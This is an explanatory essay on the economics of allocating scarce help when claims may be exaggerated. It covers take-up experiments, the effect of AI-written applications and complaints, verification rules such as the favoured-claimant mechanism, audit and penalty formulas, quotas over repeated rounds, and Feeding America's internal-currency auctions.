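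Going by the numbers, nearly four in five of the missing applicants would have received benefits, compared with about half of all applicants before the closings. This may overstate the effect on who applied, since some people may have applied anyway and been turned down because they had less help. Deshpande and Li put the net social cost of the closings at $1.2 billion. But if only the most severely disabled people deserve benefits, the closings do more good than harm by their calculation.

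In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) reduced the burden of getting food assistance. They randomly divided about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania into three groups. All were aged 60 or over and probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. One group got a letter saying that they probably qualified, another got the letter and an offer of help with the application by phone, and the third got neither. Within nine months, 6% of the third group had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the letter and 18% of those who were also offered help.

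The people who enrolled because of the letter or the help applying had higher incomes and better health than those who enrolled without either, which seems to support the idea that burdens screen out the less needy. But about 70% of the people contacted never called, and they looked needier than those who did. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's estimates suggest that the needier people were, the more they underestimated the benefits of applying. This contradicts the premise that claimants know what the help is worth to them.

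### Why the studies disagree

The three studies involved different burdens and different groups of people. In Indonesia, the alternative to applying was an official list that missed many poor households, so the registration sites also gave those households a way to apply. In the US disability programme, the closings took away help with complicated forms from people who struggled with them. In Pennsylvania, the letters and phone help reached people who were willing to respond to a letter, and the neediest people were often unwilling to respond.

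The studies also measured targeting differently. Alatas and colleagues used consumption, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo used benefit levels and health, and Deshpande and Li mainly used the share of applicants who qualified. By that last measure, the Pennsylvania experiment barely changed targeting, because about 75% of applications succeeded in each of the three groups. The studies therefore don't support a general claim that burdens help or harm targeting. They support a small burden followed by a reasonably accurate check more than they support making forms harder.

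### When AI does the paperwork

AI tools can now complete forms and write appeals in minutes. In the food parcel example, such a tool would let Maria apply despite her difficulty with reading, but it would also spare Tom his half hour. Paperwork would no longer separate them, and the allocator would need another way to choose. An in-person queue would work as before.

The clearest measurements come from hiring. Employers on Freelancer.com, an online labour platform, receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely each application was tailored to the job, which had been a sign of the worker's ability. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that when the platform gave some workers an AI tool for writing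 cover letters, letters became more tailored, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. Employers relied more on work histories.

*Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved the letters of weaker applicants most but did not get them more interviews, partly because the improvements came in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. Benefit claims may be different, since a clear account of an applicant's circumstances can matter more to a benefits decision than a polished cover letter does to a hiring decision.

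British public bodies report receiving large numbers of AI-written letters. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Guardian, cites an organisation of local government lawyers as saying that most complaints are now ten times as long as before, with one running to about 200 pages. An MP's caseworker estimated that AI had played some part in half of the emails her office received. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests, but that was only 5% above the previous peak, a much smaller increase than the one reported in the length of complaints.

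Li and Qiu's model offers one explanation for the growing length. If inflating a score in the two-claimant example takes a tenth as much effort as before and the higher score still wins, the top claimant presents a score of about 10 instead of 1.25. She has to inflate far more to stay ahead when inflation is easier. Her effort wastes 90% of the item's value, and both claimants would be better off with a coin toss.

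Some of the extra claims surely come from people with good cases who could not have written them before. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, attributes a fivefold rise in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator to ordinary people using AI, not bad actors. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that judges are concerned about AI adding to the number of claims, and that the backlog of individual claims rose 55% to 64,000. These figures don't show how many of the new claims were justified, or how many AI caused.

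The backlog could itself become an ordeal. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in disability applications after offices closed to crowding at the remaining offices, and only 4% to longer drives. If AI-written claims cause similar crowding, people who need help quickly will suffer most, including those who never used AI.

Some British bodies now limit the length of complaints or require a fixed template, according to 凤凰网. These rules save staff time and mean people gain less by inflating their complaints, but they cannot restore what effort used to reveal. To learn that, an allocator needs information that a writing tool cannot improve, like the work histories that employers turned to.

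## Which claims should be checked before help is given?

An allocator can check claims itself, for example by visiting a home or calling an employer, to get information that a writing tool cannot improve. But checks use time and money that could have gone toward help. Economists call the problem of deciding when a claim is worth checking "costly state verification."

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, studied people who agree to share risks when each person's income is private unless someone pays to verify it. Townsend found that the best contracts with a fixed rule for checking require verification of bad outcomes but not good ones. For example, an insurer does not inspect customers who make no claim, and a lender does not audit a firm that repays in full. People have no reason to falsely report a good outcome, because doing so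 would cost them money. Townsend also showed that checking at random can make some people better off than a fixed rule does, without making anyone worse off.

These contracts rely on payments. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) removes the payments and adds rival claimants, which makes the problem much more like the one a hospital or benefit office faces.

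### The cost of keeping claimants honest

In the model, an allocator has one good that every claimant wants. Each claimant knows their own need, t, but the allocator knows only how likely each level of need is. One claimant's need reveals nothing about another's. The allocator can check a claim at a cost c, which reveals the claimant's true need. It cannot charge or fine anyone, so the worst it can do to a liar is refuse them the good. It tries to maximise the need of the person it helps, minus the cost of checking.

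Let P(t) be the chance that a claimant who reports t gets the good if the report is true, and let Q(t) be the chance that they get it after passing a check. Someone who falsely reports t gets the good only if the allocator doesn't check, which happens with chance P(t) − Q(t). Honesty is therefore best if, for every true need s and every report t,

P(s) ≥ P(t) − Q(t).

The liar's true need does not appear on the right-hand side, so a given lie works equally well for everyone. The people most tempted to lie are those with the lowest chance of getting the good honestly. If that lowest chance is φ, the allocator must check reports of t often enough to make Q(t) at least P(t) − φ, and it has no reason to check more often than that. Each claimant then contributes to the allocator's net value the average of

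P(t) × (t − c) + φ × c.

The first term counts a check on every recipient. The second subtracts the checks that the allocator can skip because even the least needy claimant has a chance φ of receiving the good. A higher φ means fewer checks, but the good goes to people with little need more often.

### The favoured-claimant rule

In the hospital bed example, suppose each check reduces the good done by 1 unit. The hospital decides in advance to favour the first patient and asks only the second about their need. If the second patient reports 3, the first gets the bed without a check. If the second reports 9, the hospital checks, and the second gets the bed if the report is true. Neither patient can gain by lying, because the first reports nothing and the second gets the bed only after a check. Before subtracting the checks, the bed does 7.5 units of good on average, as much as if the hospital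 could see both needs. The hospital checks half the time, so the net value is 7 units, compared with 6 for a coin toss.

Ben-Porath and colleagues generalise this to any number of claimants and levels of need. The allocator chooses a favoured claimant and a threshold in advance. Each claimant's net report is their reported need minus the cost of checking them. If no other claimant has a net report above the threshold, the favoured claimant gets the good unchecked. Otherwise, the allocator checks the claimant with the highest net report, who may be the favoured claimant, and gives them the good if their report is true.

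*Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof that claimants never gain by lying under this rule. A claimant whose honest report wins gets the good for certain and cannot do better. A claimant whose honest report loses could win only by exaggerating enough to have the highest net report, and the allocator would then check the claim and refuse it. The proof holds even if the claimant knows everyone else's reports, so the rule avoids the weakness of Bayesian honesty.

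Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal rule is a favoured-claimant rule or a random mixture of equally good favoured-claimant rules.

### A worked example

Suppose two claimants have needs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a check costs 0.08. The allocator favours claimant 1. If claimant 2 reports a need of x, the allocator has two options. Giving the good to claimant 1 unchecked does 0.5 units of good on average. Asking claimant 1 for a report and checking the higher claim does

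(1 + x²) / 2 − 0.08

on average, because the higher of x and a need spread evenly between 0 and 1 averages (1 + x²) / 2. The two options are equally good when x² = 0.16, so claimant 2 triggers a check by reporting more than 0.4.

The general formula in the paper gives the same answer. It finds the trigger t* from the equation

∫₀^t* F(τ) dτ = c,

where F(τ) is the chance that the favoured claimant's need is below τ. Here F(τ) = τ, so the left-hand side is t*² / 2, and t* is the square root of 2c, or 0.4. The threshold for net reports is t* − c, or 0.32.

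Claimant 2's need is below 0.4 in 40% of cases, and the good then yields 0.5 units on average, which contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In the other 60%, the formula for checking the higher claim gives an average of 0.68, which contributes 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.408. The overall average is therefore 0.608 units.

| Rule | Chance of a check | Average need of recipient | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
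| Always check the higher claim | 100% | 0.667 | 0.587 |
| Favour claimant 1, check if claimant 2 reports more than 0.08 | 92% | 0.667 | 0.593 |
| Favour claimant 1, check if claimant 2 reports more than 0.4 | 60% | 0.656 | 0.608 |

The best rule gives up about 0.011 in the recipient's average need and saves 0.032 in checking. The good goes to the less needy person only when claimant 2's need is greater but still below 0.4. This happens 8% of the time, and the difference between the two needs is then small.

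The allocator should sometimes favour itself. For example, a hospital may want to keep its last bed free for an emergency. If keeping the good is worth 0.4 to the allocator, which is above the threshold of 0.32, the allocator should give the good away only when a claim of more than 0.48 passes a check.

### Why it pays to favour someone who is hard to check

When claimants differ, the allocator favours the one with the highest t* − c. This value rises with the cost of checking. The allocator checks the favoured claimant least often, so it saves most by favouring someone who is expensive to check. It should also lean towards claimants who are likely to have greater needs and towards those whose needs are more predictable, since checking a predictable claimant would reveal less.

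Suppose that checking claimant 1 now costs 0.18, perhaps because she lives far away and has few documents, while checking claimant 2 still costs 0.08. Favouring claimant 1 yields a net value of 0.596, compared with 0.571 for favouring claimant 2. It is therefore better to favour the claimant who costs more to check, whereas many offices reject claims that lack paperwork.

Under the rule, people also gain by being hard to check. If both checks cost 0.08 and the allocator favours claimant 2, claimant 1 gets the good 42% of the time. If she raises the cost of checking her to 0.18, for example by keeping chaotic records, she becomes the favoured claimant and gets it 58% of the time, while the allocator's net value falls from 0.608 to 0.596. Ben-Porath and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that an allocator may have to modify the rule where claimants can influence the cost. One option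 is a standard cost for each type of claim, so that claimants gain nothing by making their own records worse.

### Is it fair to favour one claimant?

In the worked example, the two claimants are alike in every way the allocator can see, yet claimant 1 gets the good 58% of the time and claimant 2 gets it 42% of the time. Ben-Porath and colleagues expect such a rule to cause political trouble. If a government favours one town when it decides where to build a hospital, the other towns may suspect bias and lobby against it. The researchers suggest that an allocator may do well to treat everyone alike, even if the allocation is somewhat worse, to show that it is impartial.

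The unfairness affects only people with lesser needs. A claimant whose need, t, is above 0.4 gets the good with chance t, whether or not the allocator favours them. A claimant whose need is below 0.4 gets it 40% of the time if favoured and never if not.

The allocator can remove even this difference by tossing a coin to decide whom to favour. Each claimant then gets the good half the time, and those with needs below 0.4 have a 20% chance each. The net value is still 0.608, because both versions of the rule are equally good, and honesty remains best whichever way the coin lands. A coin toss seems to answer the objection fully when claimants look alike, provided they can see that the toss was fair.

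The coin toss lowers the net value when claimants differ. If checking claimant 1 costs 0.18 and checking claimant 2 costs 0.08, the net value falls from 0.596 to 0.583. An agency might reasonably accept that loss to avoid explaining why it favours the person with the worst records.

### When the allocator would rather not check

The model assumes that the allocator will carry out the checks it has committed to. If claimants expect checks, they report honestly, so an allocator that receives a claim of 0.9 already believes it, and the check costs 0.08 without revealing anything new. A busy office or an AI system that decides each case on its merits therefore has a reason to skip the check, and once claimants notice, they will start to exaggerate.

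A second temptation to break the rule is easier to avoid. Suppose claimant 1, the favoured claimant, reports 0.1 and claimant 2 reports 0.35. The rule gives the good to claimant 1, but the allocator would now prefer to give it to claimant 2. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest treating the allocator as if it asks the favoured claimant for a report only when someone else's report exceeds the threshold. In this example, the allocator would hear only claimant 2's report of 0.35 and expect claimant 1's need to be 0.5, so it would have no reason to break the rule.

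The basic model also leaves out the burden a check places on the claimant. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that if everyone values the good equally, the burden on honest claimants does not change the best rule, but that is because their allocator does not count it as a loss. If a check costs an office 0.08 and the effort it takes an honest applicant is equivalent to another 0.05, an allocator that cares about applicants should count both, for a total of about 0.13. The trigger in the worked example then rises from 0.4 to about 0.5, and checks become rarer. If needier people also value the good more, the burden works like an ordeal, and the favoured-claimant rule may no longer be the best one.

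### When the allocator does not know how need varies

Calculating the threshold in the worked example requires knowing that needs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The people running a new programme rarely know anything so precise. Bayrak and colleagues look for the rule that does best in the worst case, given what little the allocator knows. In each of the three situations they study, they find a favoured-claimant rule that does this, and neither the favoured claimant nor the threshold depends on the cost of checking.

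If the allocator knows only the range of possible needs, it should favour the claimant with the highest minimum need and use that minimum as the threshold. In the worked example, the minimum is 0, so claimant 2 triggers a check by reporting a need above 0.08. If needs really are spread evenly, the net value is 0.593.

Suppose the allocator also knows that each claimant's average need is at least 0.5. If it is sure the two needs are unrelated, the threshold becomes 0.5, claimant 2 has to report more than 0.58, and the net value is 0.601. Knowing only a range and an average therefore lowers the net value by less than 0.01. But if the needs may be related, the threshold becomes 1, the highest need claimant 1 could have. Claimant 1 then always gets the good, and the net value falls to 0.5. The allocator has to allow for the possibility that claimant 1 is in great need whenever claimant 2 is,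 as two families might be after the same flood. Finding out whether needs are related may be more useful than estimating their exact distribution.

Claimants may also be unsure of their own needs. *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) finds that a favoured-claimant rule is still optimal when each claimant has only a signal of how much good the help would do and a check reveals that signal.

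When help comes in varying amounts, such as hours of home care, an allocator can keep claimants honest without knowing how needs are distributed. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, study an authority that wants to give each person a grade equal to their true ability. In their solution, everyone can have a minimum grade, g, without a check. Someone who reports a higher ability, t, gets the grade t, but is checked with probability (t − g) / t and gets nothing if the check shows the report is false.

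Suppose needs run from 0 to 1 and the floor is 0.4. The allocator checks half of all claims of 0.8, so a false claim of 0.8 brings 0.4 on average, the same as the floor. If needs are spread evenly, the allocator checks about 23% of claimants and gives out an average of 0.08 more than people need. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule can give out less excess help with as few checks, among rules under which honesty is always best, honest people never get less than they need, and liars lose no more than their award. The rule requires enough help to meet every honest claim, so it suits an open-ended entitlement better than a fixed budget.

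### Fewer checks than places

Many offices have a fixed number of inspectors and more places to fill than claims they can check. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) finds the best rule when all the claims arrive together. In its example, three claimants with needs spread evenly between 0 and 1 compete for two places, and the allocator can check only one claim. An allocator that could see everyone's needs would meet a total need of 1.25 on average, and a lottery would meet 1.

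The rule combines merit with a guarantee. By its formulas, a claim above about 0.45 wins a place outright if it is among the top two, while a claim between about 0.35 and 0.45 wins outright only if it is the highest. Any places left over go by lottery to the remaining claimants. The allocator checks one of the outright winners, chosen by a weighted draw. The weights ensure that a false claim gets past the allocator about 35% of the time, the same chance the least needy claimants have of winning a place if they are honest.

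The rule checks only one of the two recipients and achieves 1.223, which captures nearly nine-tenths of the possible improvement over a lottery. The lottery helps keep people honest, because if the top two claims always won, someone with little need would have nothing to lose by lying.

Under this rule, honesty is best only in the Bayesian sense, meaning on average over what rivals might claim. A claimant with little need who learned that both rivals had claims above 0.45 would know that no places would be left for the lottery, and would do better to lie. The favoured-claimant rule can keep honesty the best choice even if claims leak, but this rule requires the allocator to keep claims confidential until it has decided.

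An allocator of emergency housing or hospital beds can rarely wait for all the claims to arrive. *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (Taori, 2026) studies the case where claimants arrive one at a time and need an immediate answer. It finds that as long as places outnumber checks, the allocator does equally well by giving the next claimant a place without a check or by checking any claim above a certain level and refusing the rest.

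The example with three claimants, two places and one check shows why. If the first claimant gets a place unchecked, that place does 0.5 units of good on average, and one place and one check remain for the other two claimants. The allocator then checks the second claimant if they report more than 0.5 and otherwise saves the place for the third. This adds 0.625 on average, for a total of 1.125.

Alternatively, the allocator checks the first claimant if they report more than 0.5. Half the time they do, and their need averages 0.75. The allocator then has no checks left, so the other place does 0.5 units of good, for a total of 1.25. The other half of the time, the allocator turns the first claimant away and gives places to the next two, for a total of 1. The average is again 1.125. Being selective early does more good with the first place but leaves no check for the second.

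When places and checks are equal in number, checking is strictly better. An office with 100 places and 60 checks can therefore give out the first 40 places without checks, then start checking when 60 of each remain. This would be simple to run, but it depends on people arriving in random order. If people learned that the first 40 places were given out unchecked, those who needed help least might be the quickest to apply.

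### Checks that can be wrong

All these rules assume that a check reveals the truth. According to *Optimal object assignment mechanisms with imperfect type verification* (Pereyra and Silva, 2020), if checks were also free, the allocator could help exactly the right people by checking only the highest claims and withholding everything if it found a lie. A small chance of error is enough to undo this. In the worked example, if a check misses one lie in ten, an unfavoured claimant with a need of 0.1 gets nothing by being honest but has a 10% chance of getting the good by claiming a need of 1.

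Ben-Porath and colleagues show that if checks are nearly perfect, a rule close to the favoured-claimant rule is nearly optimal. If checks reveal nothing, the allocator should help the person with the highest expected need. They leave open what to do when checks fall between these extremes, as most medical assessments and interviews probably do.

An allocator with several imperfect tests can choose one to suit the claim. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (2025) compares tests by how well they separate people who truly have a given condition from people who pretend to have it. It proves that if one test is best at this for a particular claim, the allocator loses nothing by always using it for that claim. For example, someone who claims to be unable to see should have an eye test, even if a general medical examination is better for most other claims.

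Pereyra and Silva (2023) point out in *Optimal assignment mechanisms with imperfect verification* that the allocator should ignore what people say and go by their test results when the goods are identical, there are many claimants, and the test is free but imperfect. Claims become useful when the goods differ in quality.

The main example can also be described as a housing problem. A council has enough good flats for half of its applicants and enough basic flats for everyone. Half of the applicants have high needs and get 4 units of benefit from a good flat and 2 from a basic one. The others get 2 from a good flat and 1 from a basic one. The council cannot tell which applicants have high needs, but an assessment gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and people with high needs tend to score higher. If the council gives good flats to everyone who scores above 0.5, the average benefit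 is 2.375, compared with 2.5 under perfect information.

The council can do better by offering a choice before the assessment. On the safe track, applicants are guaranteed at least a basic flat and get a good one if they score at least 0.64. On the risky track, they get a good flat if they score at least 0.36, but nothing if they score below 0.15. Applicants with high needs expect to score well, so they choose the risky track. The others gain nothing by copying them, because they are much more likely to score below 0.15. The average benefit rises from 2.375 to 2.415, about a third of the way to the 2.5 that perfect information would allow.

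Pereyra and Silva see a similar arrangement in Hungarian university admissions, where applicants can choose a harder exam that may earn them extra points. In the housing example, about 2% of applicants with high needs get no flat, even though basic flats stand empty, because the council has to leave them homeless to stop others from choosing the risky track. The tracks work only if people can predict their own scores. An applicant with high needs who plays down an illness, or does not know how serious it is, may choose the safe track, which cuts the chance of a good flat from about 87% to 59%.

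## Can later audits, penalties and repeated dealings keep claims truthful?

When a need is urgent, the allocator helps first and audits some claims afterwards. An ambulance service cannot inspect a caller's home before it sends a crew, and a family with nothing to eat cannot wait while a caseworker phones an employer. By the time of an audit, a liar has already had the bed, food or money that an earlier check could have refused, so audits keep people honest only if the allocator can still take something away.

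### How often an allocator has to audit

Suppose a false claim brings in g, and an audit exposes it with probability p. A claimant whose lie comes to light repays g and pays a penalty F on top. The liar therefore keeps g with probability 1 − p and loses F with probability p. Lying does not pay if

(1 − p) × g − p × F ≤ 0, which means p ≥ g / (g + F).

If a false claim is worth $1,000 and the penalty is $500 on top of repayment, the allocator has to expose two thirds of false claims to deter lying. A penalty of $4,000 lowers that to one fifth. If liars only have to repay what they took, the allocator has to expose every false claim, because anyone who might get away with a lie loses nothing by trying.

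The p in the formula is the chance that a lie is exposed, which is lower than the chance of an audit if audits miss some lies. If audits catch four lies in five, they have to cover 25% of claims when the penalty is $4,000 and 83% when it is $500. With repayment alone, auditing every claim would not be enough.

The required rate falls if honest claimants also get something that liars forfeit. Suppose an applicant would receive $400 by telling the truth and $1,000 by lying, but loses the full $1,000 if an audit exposes the lie. An undetected lie then gains only $600, and the condition becomes p ≥ 600 / (1,000 + F).

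| Penalty on top of repayment | Exposure needed if honesty brings nothing | Exposure needed if honesty brings $400 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | 60% |
| $500 | 67% | 40% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 30% |
| $4,000 | 20% | 12% |

Meir and colleagues, whose rule gives everyone a minimum amount without a check, derive a formula of the same form. They also prove that if some people qualify for nothing and liars lose only their award, an allocator has to check everyone to give each person exactly what they are due. They apply their rule to US incomes in 2013, assuming a tax authority could take the entire income of anyone who cheated. The authority would have to audit 30% of people to collect exactly what each owed. If it capped the top tax rate at 25%, it would have to audit only 14.6% and would lose very little revenue.

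### Why penalties on poor claimants are limited

An allocator cannot collect more than a claimant has, which limits the use of the rare audits and very large penalties that the formula seems to favour. If a claimant has spent the $1,000 and has $300 left, she can lose at most $300, so she comes out $700 ahead even if she is certain an audit will expose her. An agency can deduct the rest of the penalty from her future benefits, but she may need that help by then.

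Larger penalties also do more harm to each honest claimant who is wrongly penalised. Suppose claims are worth $1,000 and audits mistakenly find a lie in 2% of the honest claims they check. With a $500 penalty and just enough audits to deter lying, one honest claimant in 75 loses $1,500, the claim plus the penalty. With a $4,000 penalty, fewer audits are needed, and one in 250 loses $5,000. The average loss per honest claimant is $20 in both cases, so the larger penalty only concentrates the harm on fewer people. If the programme serves the poor, those people are among the least able to afford the loss.

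In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-Post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2016) give further reasons why an allocator may be unable to punish a liar in full. The liar enjoys the prize until the allocator takes it away, a court may side with the liar, and the allocator may never learn the truth. Their examples are an agency that blacklists a charity after a failed project, a college that withdraws the rest of a scholarship, and a firm that dismisses a new employee. They represent all these limits with one number, c, the fraction of the winner's benefit that the allocator can destroy. They then study which rule does the most good when c is less than 1.

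### Drawing lots from a shortlist

In the model, several claimants want one prize, and each privately knows how much good the prize would do if they won it. The allocator hears their claims and picks a winner. It then learns the winner's true need without using any resources, and destroys a fraction c of the benefit if the winner lied.

Giving the prize to the highest claim does not keep claims truthful, even though the allocator always discovers a lie afterwards. Claimants with little need have almost no chance of winning honestly, so they gain by lying even if they keep only a fraction of the prize. Once they claim the maximum, everyone else has to do the same, and the allocator is left picking at random, as in the hospital bed example.

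Honesty is best only if the least needy claimant's chance of winning is at least 1 − c times the best chance anyone can get by lying, where c is the share of the benefit the allocator can destroy. If that share is three quarters, the least needy must have at least a quarter of the most needy's chance. The allocator therefore has to give people with little need a real chance of winning and limit the chance of those with the greatest need.

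When there are many claimants, the best rule is a lottery among a shortlist. The shortlist includes everyone who reports a need above a threshold and a random fraction of everyone else, and the allocator draws the winner from it. Suppose ten claimants have needs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and c is three quarters. Under Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's formulas, the threshold is two thirds, and about a quarter of the claimants below it are shortlisted. A claimant above the threshold has a 20% chance of winning, and one below it has a 5% chance. Someone below the threshold who lies raises their chance to 20% but keeps only a quarter of the benefit, so they gain nothing by lying.

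The allocator does the most good by using only two levels of chance, as far apart as honesty allows. It therefore draws lots among the shortlisted, even when some of them need the prize much more than others. If it gave the very neediest a 40% chance, it would have to give everyone at least 10% to keep the least needy honest. With ten claimants, those minimums would already add up to 100%, leaving nothing to raise the neediest to 40%.

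With few claimants, an honest person with little need has a fair chance of winning, and the allocator can make more use of the claims. The best rule gives the prize to the highest claim but accepts only claims between a lower and an upper limit. In the same example with two claimants, the limits are 0.44 and 0.78. Someone with a need of 0.2 reports 0.44 and wins only if the other claimant also reports 0.44 and loses the coin toss, which happens 22% of the time. If they reported 0.78, they would win 89% of the time but keep only a quarter of the benefit, so on average they would still get about 22% of the full benefit.

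| Claimants | Best rule when c is three quarters | Average need of winner | Average if the allocator could see needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Highest claim between two limits | 0.650 | 0.667 |
| 3 | Shortlist and lottery | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 10 | Shortlist and lottery | 0.667 | 0.909 |
| 100 | Shortlist and lottery | 0.667 | 0.990 |

Once there are three claimants, adding more does not raise the winner's average need. A larger pool is more likely to include someone in great need, which would help an allocator that could see needs, but this allocator cannot favour that person strongly enough. Stronger penalties do help. With a large pool, increasing c from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the winner's average need from 0.59 to 0.76.

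The rule is hard to defend in public. In the example, one winner in three is below the threshold, and the allocator shortlisted these winners knowing that they needed the prize less. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk compare this to stories on job forums about personnel departments that throw away an arbitrary pile of applications. If an allocator dropped the less needy from the shortlist after hearing honest claims, it would do better that one time, but applicants would then stop making honest claims.

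### Rationing high claims over many rounds

An allocator that deals with the same claimants repeatedly can discourage exaggeration without audits. A scanner this week and a scanner next week are different goods, so the allocator can make claimants choose between them, just as the two households had to choose between flats.

Suppose two clinics share a mobile scanner and plan ten weeks ahead. In any week, a clinic's need for the scanner is 9 with 30% probability and 3 otherwise. Each clinic knows its own needs for all ten weeks. The allocator lets each clinic report a need of 9 in only three of the ten weeks. The clinic that reports the higher need gets the scanner, and a coin toss settles ties.

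A report of 9 raises a clinic's chance of getting the scanner that week from 35% to 85%. This increase is worth 4.5 units if the clinic's need really is 9 and 1.5 units if its need is 3. A clinic that uses a high report in a week when its need is 3 has one fewer for a week when its need is 9, so it loses 3 units on average. It does best by reporting 9 when that is true, as far as the quota allows.

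The quota forces some false reports. A clinic has exactly three high-need weeks out of ten only 27% of the time. If it has five, it must understate its need twice, and if it has one, it will claim high need in two ordinary weeks. On average, 1.1 of its ten reports are false. The scanner still does 5.72 units of good a week, compared with 4.8 for a coin toss and 6.06 if the allocator could see every need. Over 100 weeks with a quota of 30, fewer than 4% of reports are false and the scanner's weekly average rises to about 5.95 units.

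Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, prove a general version of this result. It covers any decision that a group faces many times and any rule for making it that is efficient on average. Each person has a quota and must report each kind of preference as often as it is expected to occur. As the number of decisions grows, the share that match the efficient rule approaches 100%. Someone who is as truthful as the quota permits gets close to the average payoff they would get under that rule, whatever the others do, and groups that coordinate their lies gain almost nothing. Jackson and Sonnenschein trace the idea to a 1982 paper by Townsend, in which a person with an uncertain income may claim a bad year only a limited number of times.

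The published *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected the definition of "approximately truthful". The result holds only with a looser limit than the original on how many false reports a person might have to make.

The theorem assumes that the allocator knows how often each level of need occurs, that needs in one round reveal nothing about needs in another, and that the value of help in one round does not depend on what a claimant got before. The last assumption fails when, for example, a patient who has had one scan no longer needs a second. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) studies the other two in a related setting, where someone hands several decisions to a better-informed agent. It finds that linking the decisions brings no benefit if that person knows nothing about how the decisions' circumstances are related and wants to guard against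 the worst case.

### A currency that buys only help

A budget of artificial money lets claimants show how much more they want one thing than another, whereas a quota treats every high claim alike. The best-documented case is Feeding America, a nonprofit that distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks in the United States.

Until 2005, Feeding America offered each truckload of food to the food bank at the front of a queue (Prendergast 2017, *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*). A food bank's place depended on how much food it had received relative to its "Goal Factor", roughly the number of poor people in its area. It had four to six hours to accept a load, and any load it refused still counted as food received. The system gave each area about the same weight of food per poor person. But three quarters of the food banks' supplies came from elsewhere, and Feeding America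 knew little about those supplies. It offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, whose warehouse was already full of them.

Under the new Choice System, food banks bid for truckloads with a currency called shares, which they cannot exchange for money. Each gets a budget in proportion to its Goal Factor. Feeding America holds sealed-bid auctions twice a day, and at midnight it redistributes the day's spent shares among all the food banks in the same proportions. A food bank that exaggerates its desire for cereal by bidding high therefore has fewer shares to spend on pasta the next day.

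The committee that designed the system included food bank directors who distrusted markets. One told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." Many of the system's rules protect small food banks, which can borrow shares and bid jointly for part of a truckload. Bids can also be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load nobody wants.

Prendergast argued for charging winners the second-highest bid, which gives bidders less reason to hide what a load is worth to them. The committee chose a simpler rule: winners pay what they bid. A food bank can therefore gain by bidding somewhat less than a load is worth to it, so the system does not meet the strict definition of incentive compatibility. The bids still revealed unexpected preferences. A pound of cereal sold for as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, mainly because food banks already had so much produce.

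The food banks that bought mostly cheaper food tended to have fewer supplies of their own. They ended up with 66% more of the cheaper food and 10% more of the expensive food than under the old system, partly because well-supplied food banks left some shares unspent. In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2022) estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year, and that food banks saved another $16 million a year by collecting food closer to home. Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds. These are comparisons over time, so something other than the auctions may explain part of the growth in donations. The system was still running twenty years later, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

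How a food bank spends the currency shows what it needs most, but not whether it needs more help than another food bank. The Goal Factor determines that, and a food bank cannot change its Goal Factor by bidding. Feeding America therefore avoided asking food banks how much help they needed overall, the question they had the strongest reason to answer falsely. An allocator could not copy this part of the design without a trustworthy outside measure of total need.

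Prendergast credits two unusual conditions for the system's success. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that misses out today will soon find something similar. Food banks also expect to take part indefinitely, so saved shares keep their value.

### Excluding liars from future rounds

Both quotas and budgets require the allocator to know roughly how often each claimant will be in need. Dai and colleagues study an allocator that lacks this knowledge and uses audits instead. In each round, the allocator gives one good to the claimant who reports the greatest need, on a scale from 0 to 1, and can then audit the winner. Its only penalty for lying is to ignore the liar's claims in every later round, since it cannot take the good back or impose a fine.

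A liar keeps the gain g but risks losing V, the benefit they expect from all future rounds. To deter lying, the allocator has to audit with a probability p of at least g / V, so that the expected loss, p × V, is at least as large as the gain. Suppose a claimant expects an average benefit of 0.2 per round, and a lie gains at most 1. With 250 rounds left, they expect 50 in future benefits, so a 2% chance of an audit is enough. With 50 rounds left, the chance has to be 10%, and with five, the allocator has to audit every time. Once fewer than five rounds are left, even a certain audit does not deter a lie that gains 1.

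The simplest version audits winners at a constant rate p. With K claimants and T rounds, the total loss compared with always helping the neediest is at most K(K − 1) / p, and the allocator makes p × T audits on average. For example, if there are five claimants, 10,000 rounds and a 10% audit rate, the loss is at most 200 units of benefit and the allocator makes 1,000 audits on average. Many of those audits happen early, when claimants have too much to lose to risk lying, and the rate is too low to deter anyone near the end.

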